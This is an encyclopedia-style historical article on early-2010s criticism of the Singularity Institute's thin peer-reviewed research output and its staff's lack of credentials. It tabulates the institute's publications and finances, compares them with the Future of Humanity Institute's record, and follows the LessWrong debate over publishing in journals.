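# Criticism of the Singularity Institute's research output and credentials before 2014

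## The institute and its research before 2011

The Singularity Institute was a small American research charity that worked on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded it in July 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. It has been called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013. Its staff thought that machines would eventually become smarter than people, that the result would be either very good or very bad for humanity, and that hardly anyone else was working to make it good. Readers, donors and other researchers came to ask why, if so much was at stake, the institute had published so little that a university would recognise as research.

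### From building an AI to making one safe

The founders first meant to build a smarter-than-human AI themselves. Half a year before the institute existed, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) proposed a charity to fund a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself, using each gain in intelligence to make the next. He used "Singularity" to mean the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. He wanted the work done by 2010, preferably by 2005, because he expected nanotechnology to give people the means to wipe themselves out and hoped a superior intelligence would arrive first. He imagined starting with one or two full-time developers.

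Timelines' online *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the purpose stated on the charity's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2001 the institute started work on a programming language, Flare, as a step towards that AI, but it cancelled the project in 2003.

By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind about what the job was. He had assumed that a superintelligence would come to behave well on its own, but he now thought that nothing guaranteed this. MIRI dates the change to between 2000 and 2003. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) places the decisive moment in late 2002, when he worked out what his 1997 AI designs would have done if anyone had managed to run them. He concluded that he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. In the same essay he complained that anyone who admitted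 this lost nearly all standing among people working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual tasks. Those people respected working programs, or at least a start-up that promised some.

The institute declined to build anything, so outsiders could judge it only by what it wrote. The partial exception was OpenCog, an open-source AGI project under Ben Goertzel, who was the institute's director of research from 2007 to 2010. The institute gave OpenCog a grant in 2008 but lost interest in the project, and Goertzel stepped down. The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), a description of the programme that was circulating in April 2011, still listed AGI design and engineering as the main work of a later "Phase II". Phase I was mostly theory, with some software tools.

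The charity changed its name twice. It began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI in older documents) and later called itself the Singularity Institute (SI). In December 2012 it sold its annual conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, and agreed to take a new name so that people would stop confusing the two. Another reason, according to MIRI (2013), was that researchers had told the institute they could feel awkward working for a place whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

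### The intelligence explosion and Friendly AI

The institute considered its work urgent because it expected an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in the 1960s that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that did it better than people could design a still better designer, and so on. The institute wrote in its *Strategic Plan* (2011) that machines able to improve their own intelligence "could quickly lead to vastly more intelligent agents". But if the difficulty of finding each improvement grows faster than the machine's ability, the process slows down and there is no explosion. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued with Yudkowsky about how sudden the change would be in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, with guest posts by the institute's Carl Shulman. The institute published the posts as a book only five years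 later, in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

Friendly AI was the institute's name for an advanced AI whose goals are reliably good for people, and also for the theory needed to build one. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) tried to describe the design such a machine would need and how its psychology would differ from a human one. Karnofsky (2012), a critic, summarized the institute's reasoning in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* roughly as follows. The things people value are a tiny part of all the things a machine could be made to pursue, so unless its designers take great care, a powerful AI will pursue something else. Someone therefore has to work out a theory of "Friendliness" before the first powerful AGI arrives, and either build the AI or hand the theory to whoever does. Karnofsky thought this argument skipped important steps.

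The institute's main technical problem was how to keep a seed AI's goals fixed while it rewrote its own code. The Singularity Institute noted on its research page that giving the AI the additional goal of never changing its goals is not enough, because an AI can have that goal and still fail to achieve it. Further conditions are needed, and the institute thought nobody had seriously investigated what they were. It also planned to develop a mathematical definition of Friendly AI and a formal version of Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The institute wrote that he had so far presented CEV only informally.

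### The people and how they worked

Seven people come up again and again in the dispute:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder and research fellow, was the institute's main thinker. He never went to college, as readers of Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* learned.
- Michael Vassar was president from February 2009 until, according to Edge's *Michael Vassar*, January 2012.
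- Anna Salamon, on the full-time staff, recruited visiting fellows and tried to get the institute's ideas into academic journals.
- Carl Shulman, a researcher, worked with Salamon on the same thing.
- Peter de Blanc, a research fellow, wrote papers for a conference on AGI.
- Luke Muehlhauser came as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. He led the institute's response to its critics.
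- Louie Helm was on the staff by 2011. The appeal for donations that winter carries his first name, Louie (2011).

The institute developed online, and much of its intellectual discussion continued there. Yudkowsky and his readers first talked on mailing lists, mainly SL4, which started in 2000, and then, starting in 2006, on Hanson's blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences on that blog, a very long series of essays on rationality that he finished in April 2009. By then he had used the essays to start LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI. By August 2011 the institute claimed that the site had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month. People debated decision theory on LessWrong, and the institute found recruits there.

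In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers moved into a big house in Santa Clara, California, to work on what they called existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something close to it. Salamon (2009) then opened the scheme all year round in *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*. The projects on offer included decision theory, "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", writing journal and conference papers, planning a popular book and tidying the LessWrong wiki. The phrase "non-dangerous" reflected a worry among staff that publishing general knowledge about how to build AGI would help the wrong project finish first. Salamon asked for ability, a serious interest in rationality and a passion for reducing existential risk. A record of academic papers was one of fourteen bonus traits, along with extraversion, web design and a legal background. The institute paid for room,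 board and, where necessary, the flight. By the following summer, stays ran from a week to three months, according to *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010).

The institute's most public activity was the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that began at Stanford University in 2006 and drew about 1,000 people a year by 2011. Its speakers included Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The talks were for a general audience, and giving one did not imply agreement with the institute's views.

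In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the institute's fellows programme. Karnofsky (2011) includes figures on the institute's finances, which both sides agreed were rough estimates. People at the institute later objected that Murray did not speak for its leadership, though Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, did send comments and corrections.

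| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total spending | about $500,000 a year |
| Income over the previous year | $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel |
| Yudkowsky's salary | $80,000 |
| Vassar's salary | $60,000 |
| Willey's salary | about $50,000 |
| Salamon's salary | $36,000 |
| Fellows programme | about $15,000 a month |

The four salaries add up to $226,000 and a full year of the fellows programme to $180,000, which leaves under $100,000 for everything else. De Blanc got room and board plus $1,500 a month, but the notes are inconsistent about whether the other fellows also got the $1,500. One donor supplied between a third and a half of the income. The institute had relied on large donors before. *SIAI Fundraising*, a review of its accounts on LessWrong, found that Thiel and a few other large donors had provided most of its revenue. Theft had also cost the institute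 $118,803 in 2009, nearly a fifth of that year's receipts.

The institute had perhaps the budget of a small university research group, and spent only part of it on academic research. When Karnofsky asked what everyone was doing, Murray told him that Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of the literature on subjects such as diet, and that Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books. Salamon, Shulman, de Blanc and a colleague, Steve Rayhawk, did most of the writing for academic readers.

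### What counts as a publication

Much of the dispute is about where work was published and who had to approve it first. In peer review, an author sends a manuscript to an editor, who can reject it at once or send it to two or three specialists. These referees are usually unpaid, and the author usually doesn't learn their names. They report on whether the argument is sound and new and whether the author knows the earlier work, then advise the editor to accept the paper, reject it or ask for changes. Referees miss mistakes and seldom redo the work, so acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is right, but it is better evidence that the paper is competent and that someone outside the author's circle has read it closely. This evidence matters most to people who can't judge the work themselves, such as Karnofsky, who told the institute that he knew very little about AI research.

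A journal article normally goes through the whole review process, often with more than one round of changes, and it is common for a year to pass between submission and print. Conference talks count for little in philosophy, but in computer science conferences are often the main outlet for research. A committee has referees read complete papers against a fixed deadline and publishes the ones it accepts in a volume of proceedings. Famous conferences reject most of what they receive, while small specialist ones are much easier to get into, so readers can't tell how strictly a paper was reviewed just from knowing that it is a conference paper.

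Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection that Oxford University Press published in 2008. The editors of such collections usually invite contributions from people they know of and read the drafts, but they don't always send them to outside referees. Oxford is a respected publisher, but readers cannot tell from its name how critically a particular chapter was reviewed.

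A technical report is a paper that an organisation publishes itself, without outside review. Universities and companies publish many of them, often as an early or longer version of a paper they later submit to a journal. *Creating Friendly AI* is a technical report published by the institute. Such a report can look like a journal article, with an abstract and a list of references, and can be just as good, but nobody outside the organisation can block its publication. Blog posts also appear without outside review, though they get comments, sometimes within the hour and sometimes from people who know the subject.

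### The complaint

Critics made four separate charges, and they often made several of them in the same breath. All four were in circulation by early 2011.

Critics said the institute produced too few papers. Vassar had more or less conceded this when he took over, promising in MIRI's *Introducing Myself* (2009) to increase the institute's research output and pay particular attention to publication. That spring, a would-be volunteer commenting on *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* wrote that the last useful thing the institute had produced was CEV, then five years old.

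Critics said that the institute's writing was informal and scattered over blogs. GiveWell first commented publicly on the institute in *Singularity Summit* (2010), whose writer knew the subject only from LessWrong, *Overcoming Bias* and a conversation with Vassar. Goertzel had been the institute's director of research and had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. Even so, he reported in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)* that he had never found a clear argument for the institute's central claim and that a reader had to construct one.

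Critics said the institute's staff lacked training. Yudkowsky, who had no degree, was the most obvious example, but the doubts extended beyond formal qualifications. Karnofsky told Murray that he had little sense of whether the institute had the right team, because its people had few achievements of a kind he could recognise.

Critics also said that the people best placed to judge the work ignored it. The institute's two most prominent backers in 2011 were Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and neither was an AI researcher. One commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 essay told him that the field was ignoring him because his method was "misguided to the point of silliness and vague to the point of uselessness", not out of stupidity or academic narrowness.

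## What the institute had published

The charge that the institute wrote too few papers is the easiest of the four to check, because MIRI's website lists the research it counts as its own, with the year, authors and venue of each item. The list has twenty items for 2001 to 2010. The next one, a preprint by de Blanc, came out in May 2011, so the critics of early 2011 had only these twenty to judge. The list leaves out the Sequences and other blog writing. It also includes nothing by Goertzel, although he was director of research for about three of those years.

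### Twenty works in ten years

Nine of the twenty are conference papers, all of which went to the European Conference on Computing and Philosophy (ECAP) or its Asia-Pacific counterpart (AP-CAP). The last column of the table shows who accepted each work. "Editors" means the editors of a book, "conference" means the organisers of a conference, and "none" means the author or the institute released the work without anyone else's approval.

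| Year | Work | Authors | Where it appeared | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Creating Friendly AI 1.0 | Yudkowsky | The institute | None |
| 2004 | Coherent Extrapolated Volition | Yudkowsky | The institute | None |
| 2007 | Levels of Organization in General Intelligence | Yudkowsky | *Artificial General Intelligence* (Springer) | Editors |
| 2008 | Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk | Yudkowsky | *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford) | Editors |
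| 2008 | Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgement of Global Risks | Yudkowsky | *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford) | Editors |
| 2009 | Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal Artificial Intelligence | de Blanc | Online preprint | None |
| 2009 | Machine Ethics and Superintelligence | Shulman, Jonsson, Tarleton | AP-CAP proceedings | Conference |
| 2009 | Which Consequentialism? | Shulman, Tarleton, Jonsson | AP-CAP proceedings | Conference |
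| 2009 | Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions | Shulman, Armstrong | Presented at ECAP | Conference |
| 2009 | Changing the Frame of AI Futurism | Rayhawk, Salamon and three others | Presented at ECAP | Conference |
| 2010 | How Intelligible Is Intelligence? | Salamon, Rayhawk, Kramár | ECAP proceedings | Conference |
| 2010 | Economic Implications of Software Minds | Kaas, Rayhawk, A. Salamon, P. Salamon | ECAP proceedings | Conference |
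| 2010 | Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity | Shulman, Sandberg | ECAP proceedings | Conference |
| 2010 | Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence | Fox, Shulman | ECAP proceedings | Conference |
| 2010 | From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening | Sotala | ECAP proceedings | Conference |
| 2010 | Timeless Decision Theory | Yudkowsky | The institute | None |
| 2010 | Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks | Shulman | The institute | None |
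| 2010 | Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms | Shulman | The institute | None |
| 2010 | Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics | Tarleton | The institute | None |
| 2010 | Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence | Yudkowsky, Shulman, Salamon and four others | The institute | None |

Yudkowsky alone wrote all five works that appeared before 2009. None appeared in 2002, 2003, 2005 or 2006. When Karnofsky asked about achievements in February 2011, Murray answered that the institute had changed course a lot. He said the programming language Flare might have impressed people if Yudkowsky had not decided that it solved the wrong problem. Output increased in 2009, the year Vassar took over and promised more of it. Fifteen of the twenty works date from 2009 or 2010, and Shulman contributed to eight of them.

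Other records mostly agree with MIRI about the venues. *AI risk bibliography (draft)*, a reading list posted on LessWrong, lists the institute as publisher of *Creating Friendly AI* and dates it to 15 June 2001. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* gives the same venues as MIRI for all eight of Shulman's works. The one disagreement is over who wrote the arms control paper. MIRI credits Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, but *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) lists Shulman as the only author. In September 2011, Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, listed a forthcoming paper by both men called "Arms Races and Intelligence Explosions", according to *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications*. MIRI has probably confused the two papers.

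The three book chapters went to editors who already knew the institute, and an editor sympathetic to the author is a weaker check than an anonymous referee. Goertzel co-edited the Springer volume. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who ran the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, co-edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*. FHI was the closest thing the institute had to an academic ally.

The conference papers were very short. By Rice's count, the five that Shulman wrote or co-wrote run from 1,832 to 2,416 words and total 10,390, fewer than the 11,483 in the article he and Bostrom published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2012. In the arms control paper, Shulman asked whether governments could slow the development of intelligent machines by regulation. Sceptics had said that competition between countries would defeat any such attempt, and some pointed to failures to stop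 the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman set out how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons, but about 1,800 words left him little room to answer objections.

One reader mistook Sotala's paper for an internal publication, but a commenter on the LessWrong post *Self-skepticism* pointed out that it had appeared in the ECAP proceedings. Sotala published an extended version in the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in 2012.

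### No journal articles

In March 2011, shortly before he joined the institute, Muehlhauser told LessWrong readers that it had "no publications in established peer-reviewed journals". He thought this set it apart from almost every other research institute that had existed for ten years. He admired the institute's ideas and wanted academics to read them.

He was right about the journals, since none of the twenty works appeared in one and MIRI is unlikely to have left a journal article off its own list. He also worded his claim carefully. He knew about the conference papers and warned that many donors could tell them from articles in mainstream journals.

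The number of reviewed publications rises from zero to ten if chapters in edited books and papers in printed proceedings count, and to twelve with the two papers that MIRI lists only as presented at ECAP in 2009. Counting all twelve as reviewed is generous, because small conferences can be easy to get into. The remaining eight publications had no outside check.

LessWrong readers argued about the institute's publications in 2010. One complained that the institute had no public ties to mainstream institutions with relevant expertise. A defender replied that LessWrong was a joint project with FHI, that the Singularity Summit had partners such as Google, and that the institute's researchers had published "academic papers". Another reader objected that academics would call these "research reports" or "technical reports", and that they would count as publications only if a reputable journal accepted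 them. The objector said this would mean at least a little unbiased review, a place for others to publish criticisms, a promise to keep the paper available, and an entry in the citation indexes, and suggested that FHI might start a journal for the purpose. The reply was that suitable journals already existed, including *Minds and Machines*, and that people at the institute were working to submit their current papers. The first critic asked where the papers had appeared, since many of them did not list a venue.

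The objection was too sweeping if book chapters and conference papers count as publications, but it was right about most of the work that the institute itself cared about. In its strategic plan of August 2011, the Singularity Institute named six "foundational publications":

- *Creating Friendly AI*
- *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*
- Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter on AI and global risk
- de Blanc's paper on expected utility
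- *Timeless Decision Theory*
- Shulman's paper on "basic AI drives"

Of the six works on which the institute rested its reputation, only the 2008 chapter had gone through outside editors. Referees or editors had seen some of its other work, but none of its nine conference papers is among the six.

De Blanc's paper shows what this cost. An agent that maximises expected utility takes each possible outcome of an action, multiplies its value by its probability, and adds up the results:

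$$EU(a) = \sum_i p_i \, u_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $i$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $u_i$ is how much the agent values that outcome. De Blanc considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis about its surroundings. He argued that if there is no upper limit to how much the agent can value an outcome, the sum does not converge, because the values under stranger and stranger hypotheses grow faster than their probabilities shrink. The agent then has no expected utilities to compare when choosing an action. A specialist could check this mathematical argument line by line, so it is well suited to peer review, but MIRI still lists it only as a preprint.

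Karnofsky told Murray that the institute's publications were in philosophy, "which is of questionable relevance in my view". He was right about the field, since the nine conference papers all went to meetings on computing and philosophy. Its relevance is harder to judge, because the institute was asking what goals a machine should have as well as how to build one.

### The output as a rate

The institute published twelve reviewed works in ten years, an average of 1.2 a year. It published none in the first six years and an average of 4.5 a year in 2009 and 2010, the only two years with usable figures for both staff and money.

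*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky's 2012 critique, gives the 2009 budget as $541,080. The 2010 tax filing shows expenses of $644,669, according to ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. If the institute spent its 2009 budget, its expenses for the two years totaled $1,185,749. The table below assumes that five researchers worked throughout both years: Yudkowsky and the four people who were doing most of the academic writing by early 2011 (Salamon, Shulman, de Blanc and Rayhawk).

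| What counts | Works, 2001–2010 | Works, 2009–2010 | Per researcher per year, 2009–2010 | Per $500,000 spent, 2009–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal articles only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Also book chapters and printed conference papers | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| Also papers only presented at a conference | 12 | 9 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Everything MIRI lists | 20 | 15 | 1.5 | 6.3 |

Counting only five researchers probably makes the institute look more productive than it was. Fifteen different people, some from outside the institute, wrote the nine conference papers, and dividing the papers among all fifteen gives 0.3 per person per year.

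Measuring papers against total spending is unfair to the institute in one respect, because the total includes the Summit. *SIAI An Examination* (2011), a LessWrong review of the institute's accounts, found that all its "program service" income came from the Summit and that the 2010 Summit made a surplus. ProPublica gives that income as $158,891 for 2010, so the Summit must have cost less than that, and the institute spent at least $485,778 on everything else. It had five conference papers that year, or 3.9 per $500,000 of total spending and at most 5.1 with the Summit excluded.

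The papers' length matters more than either correction. If the other four conference papers were about as long as Shulman's, all nine together total about 18,700 words, less than two articles the length of his 2012 article with Bostrom. A donor who gave $500,000 in these years and wanted reviewed research would have got about four short reviewed papers, along with two or three unreviewed ones.

### FHI's record in the same years

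The obvious group to compare with the Singularity Institute is the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which was also small and worked on some of the same questions. FHI's publication list needs correcting first, because it included popular articles, duplicates, work by affiliates and papers from before FHI existed. It also omitted the ECAP paper that Anders Sandberg, an FHI researcher, wrote with Shulman.

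For 2009 and 2010 the list has nine different journal articles. Three are by Robin Hanson, whose main job was at George Mason University, and one is Armstrong's paper on geometry, which has nothing to do with the future of humanity. That leaves five:

- a defence by Bostrom of his argument that we may be living in a computer simulation
- Bostrom's "Pascal's mugging", a three-page piece in the philosophy journal *Analysis*
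- a survey of the ethics of cognitive enhancement
- a paper on how to judge risks with very low probabilities and very high stakes
- a paper on why the record of past catastrophes may mislead us about the risk of extinction

FHI had five journal articles and the institute had none. Earlier, between 2006 and 2008, FHI listed articles in *Ethics*, *Synthese* and *Minds and Machines*, while the institute had three book chapters.

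But all nine of the institute's conference papers are about AI, and none of FHI's five articles is. By 2010, the institute had published more academic work on the dangers of advanced AI than FHI had, though in shorter papers and less demanding venues. FHI published on subjects that philosophy and risk journals already covered, while few journals had specialists who could referee work on the institute's subject.

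The comparison with FHI has other limits. University researchers have a strong incentive to write journal articles because hiring and promotion depend on them, and an Oxford affiliation may help with editors. The institute also put effort into a large conference and a website. This report has no matching figure for FHI's spending, so these lists don't show which group produced more research per dollar.

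Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, acknowledged that the institute "lacks FHI's publishing productivity and its university credibility". He thought FHI could bring academic respectability to the subject, while the institute could hire unusual people and try unusual projects. He quoted Bostrom as saying that there was an advantage in having one platform inside academia and one outside it.

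### The reply that the institute was building a movement

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky wrote that the institute's "per-person output in terms of publications seems low", but he gave no number. He was more worried that the core staff seemed to spend their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, which he thought did little to advance the theory of Friendly AI or to reach the people most likely to build AGI.

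Muehlhauser agreed that the institute had "focused mostly on movement-building rather than direct research", because until very recently it had lacked the money and the interested people to form a Friendly AI team. Such a team would need at least a few million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians who cared about the problem. Someone had to find those mathematicians or persuade them to care, and LessWrong, the Summit and *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long piece of fan fiction by Yudkowsky, served that purpose. Muehlhauser's impression was that the fan fiction and the Sequences had done more to make people aware of AI risk than a batch of clear academic papers normally would.

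At least one important donor had come to the institute in the way this defence suggests. In a call in May 2011, Karnofsky asked Jaan Tallinn whether the institute had produced any papers or tools likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn said he knew little about its research output. He said he valued the institute most, by far, for pointing out the problem in the first place (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, edited transcript). It was the first group to bring the problem to his attention, and he had found that AI developers were not necessarily aware of it.

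The defence explains well where the time went, but it is less convincing as a reason for publishing so little. The movement was still nowhere near bringing in a few million dollars a year. By ProPublica's figures, donations fell from $756,002 in 2010 to $664,211 in 2011, then rose to about $1 million in 2012. The Singularity Institute also did not regard papers as a distraction from winning support. Its strategic plan of August 2011 made research for a public audience one of its top priorities, partly because publishing more would raise its credibility and so help it raise funds and work with the most talented researchers. If that was true in 2011, it was presumably also true in 2005, when the institute published nothing.

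## The argument over journals and blog posts

Muehlhauser raised the institute's lack of journal articles in March 2011, before he had a position there. By June 2012 he had changed his mind about it twice, and LessWrong readers argued with him each time. Hardly anyone thought the institute wrote enough, but people disagreed about who the writing was for and whether peer review could add anything to it.

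### Muehlhauser's case for journals

Muehlhauser (2011), in *How SIAI could publish in mainstream cognitive science journals*, wrote that he had read about 80% of the literature on machine ethics, the academic field that studies how to make machines act ethically. He thought that on the most important issues the field still hadn't got as far as Yudkowsky had by about 2001. He put some of the blame on the institute, which had never explained its ideas in the field's own journals or vocabulary. He could see the attraction of that, since researchers who skip hundreds of mostly useless papers get more done. But he gave five reasons to change:

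- Donors who knew the difference between a conference paper and a journal article would take the institute more seriously.
- It would look less like a cult.
- Staff would spend less time on questions like "Why not just program the AI to maximize human happiness?", because they could point to a short article instead of dozens of interlinked blog posts.
- Capable academics might help. His example was Gert-Jan Lokhorst, who was interested in the same problems and had perhaps never heard of Yudkowsky.
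- Critics would respond, and some of what they wrote would be right.

Donations and reputation depend on persuading people, but a group that didn't care what anyone thought of it could still want help and criticism to get the right answer.

Muehlhauser had never published in a philosophy journal himself and was passing on what published authors advised. The easiest way in, he wrote, is to be a respected academic at a major university, or to find one as a co-author. For everyone else he described six steps:

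1. Learn the style, which in practice means reading hundreds of journal articles.
2. Use the existing vocabulary and categories, or at least explain them before arguing for new ones.
3. Cite the earlier work, and explain which question the paper answers and why the existing answers fall short.
4. Send a decent third draft to the philosophers whose work it discusses, then revise. Their comments may take a month or two.
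5. Start with established but less prestigious journals.
6. Be realistic about who can do all this. Muehlhauser called the reading a "godawful slog" and suggested that people with brilliant ideas and no patience for research should team up with someone who enjoys it.

### Rewriting Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Muehlhauser illustrated the advice by imagining that it was 2004 and he and Yudkowsky were writing the paper on Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) for a journal. He didn't present this as a criticism, because Yudkowsky had not written the paper for one.

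A journal paper would first have to explain its subject, which was how to design an AI's goals so that it behaves as people want. About two dozen works on this subject existed by 2004, under the names "artificial morality", "computational ethics" or, in Yudkowsky's case, "Friendly AI". The paper would cite this literature and use one of its terms.

Yudkowsky introduced the word "volition" with an example in which you must choose between two boxes. You guess that box A contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. You will decide to take box A, yet in some sense you want box B, and Yudkowsky called that sense your volition. Muehlhauser thought the new word was unnecessary because philosophers already distinguish wanting something as a means from wanting it as an end, and already write about "informed desires", the desires a person would have with all the facts. Referees would expect a paper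 to use one version of this vocabulary and cite the people who use it, such as the philosopher David Sobel.

"Extrapolation" was a worse problem, because Yudkowsky used the word for two different things. Suppose you value the diamond at 1 and an empty box at 0, and you think there is a 60% chance that the diamond is in box A. The expected utilities are

$$EU(A) = 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6, \qquad EU(B) = 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$$

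so you take A. If someone tells you where the diamond is, the probabilities become 0 and 1 and you take B. Your beliefs have changed but your values have not. CEV, however, also covers what people would want if they "had grown up farther together" and were more like the people they wished they were. A different upbringing can change the values themselves, so that you no longer care about diamonds at all. To a philosopher this is a separate process, and Muehlhauser cited work from 2004 on how reward signals in the brain might turn something a person wants only as a means into something the person wants for its own sake.

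The difference matters for an AI that is supposed to act on the result. The diamond has a definite location, so the AI can be right or wrong about it. What you would value after a different upbringing depends on which upbringing someone chooses, and a competent referee would probably have asked who chooses and how.

| In the 2004 paper | In a journal version |
|---|---|
| Volition | Informed desire, or what an agent would want if fully informed |
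| Extrapolation (the diamond) | Correcting a mistake about means |
| Extrapolation (growing up together) | A change in ends |
| Spread | Uncertainty |
| Muddle | Inconsistency or incoherence |

The paper also cites nobody, though some citations would have helped Yudkowsky's case. Muehlhauser thought neuroscience overwhelmingly confirmed Yudkowsky's beliefs about the complexity of human wishes, but a journal's editors would want Yudkowsky to cite that research, such as Kent Berridge's work on pleasure and desire, instead of relying on readers' intuitions.

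The standard vocabulary proved useful almost at once. Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, searched for the terms Muehlhauser had supplied and found that some of his objections to CEV, which he had thought of independently, were standard for theories of this type. Muehlhauser didn't know whether Yudkowsky could answer them. He had tried several times to read the paper but got too confused to finish, partly because of the double meaning of "extrapolation".

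Yudkowsky agreed that CEV needed rewriting, but he didn't want to rewrite it for philosophers. He had opened Sobel's paper hoping to learn how to define an extrapolated volition, and had given up after a couple of pages. He wanted to reach the general public and competent AGI researchers, and suggested that anyone in philosophy with something to contribute should "rewrite it in English". Muehlhauser conceded that Sobel was hard to read, but answered that AGI researchers read *Minds and Machines* and *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, the journals he had in mind. According to Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky also accepted that the distinction between the two kinds of extrapolation was useful, and had left it out because the CEV paper didn't go into enough detail to need it. Yudkowsky's other reason for not doing the rewrite was that only he and Shulman could write such papers, and he was busy with a book.

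### The reversal of April 2011

Within weeks Muehlhauser had moved most of the way to Yudkowsky's position. On 10 April he posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals* (Muehlhauser 2011), which gives four:

- Work on websites, such as Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints, seemed to have attracted more attention and done more good than the same people's journal articles.
- Journal articles take a lot of time, money and expertise.
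- Journals are averse to novelty, and reviewers are biased.
- The institute could more easily collaborate with established academics and influence them, as Shulman was doing.

This was the whole post, and when a reader asked for a fuller argument, Muehlhauser replied that he probably wouldn't take the time, though his reasons needed one. As a commenter observed, Bostrom's preprints presumably went on to appear in journals, so they are an argument for both posting preprints and publishing in journals. A mathematician added that people in mathematics are somewhat more likely to read a preprint once a major journal has accepted it. If Shulman ended up as a co-author on his collaborators' papers, the institute would be publishing in journals after all.

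There was some evidence that academics would read unreviewed work. One commenter had read a dissertation on how to act under uncertainty about what is right, from Rutgers, which has one of the top-ranked philosophy departments. Its introduction names John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as its three inspirations. The commenter still wanted the institute to publish in mainstream venues.

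Muehlhauser's list didn't mention how referees improve a paper, so a reader who clearly knew the process described it. Editors often return a promising submission with "revise and resubmit" and a detailed list of criticisms, and this usually turns a pretty good paper into a really good one. Review also "keeps the author honest". On a personal website, an author can make unreasonable claims, misdescribe an opponent's position or cite only the literature that supports their case. Specialists would notice these problems, but other readers have to rely on referees to catch them.

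Other readers tested this against the case of Grigori Perelman, who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and posted his proof online in 2002 and 2003. But other mathematicians worked through the proof and published refereed accounts of it, and the foundation offering a million-dollar prize waited until it had stood unchallenged in published form for some years. One reader wondered whether anyone would have looked at the proof if Perelman had been "just 'some guy' with no reputation as a mathematician", which was much closer to the institute's situation. The best answer anyone gave was the example of Srinivasa Ramanujan, a self-taught mathematician who wrote to three Cambridge academics before the First World War and got a serious reading from one of them, although nobody knows how many people like him gave up.

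Perelman's proof shows that work can be right without a journal's approval, but it is a poor guide to how an outsider should treat unreviewed work in general, because most of that work is by people less able than Perelman. On the other side, a commenter pointed out that journals prefer some kinds of results to others, so a person who reads only published papers gets a distorted and outdated picture, since the average delay at several journals was well over a year.

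### The answer on rigour and the Polymath Project

Muehlhauser invited questions from LessWrong within hours of becoming executive director, and he answered some of them on video in December 2011. A reader called quartz claimed that essentially no academics believed the institute did high-quality research, and asked how Muehlhauser would deal with its "perceived and actual lack of rigor". In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2011) first took this as a question about journals. He said that the institute's lack of journal publications had once been his biggest worry about it, but that he had changed his mind.

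He gave mostly the same reasons as in April, now with some numbers. He said that blog posts and preprints have more readers, that journals impose needless requirements, and that reviewers have a "normal aversion to stuff that sounds weird". Publication takes between 4 months and 2 years. He also said that writers spend most of their time on an article after the journal has accepted it, putting "dozens and dozens and dozens of hours" into adjusting sentences when the ideas are already on paper. Academics have to put up with this to get tenure, but the institute's staff weren't seeking tenure and were in a hurry.

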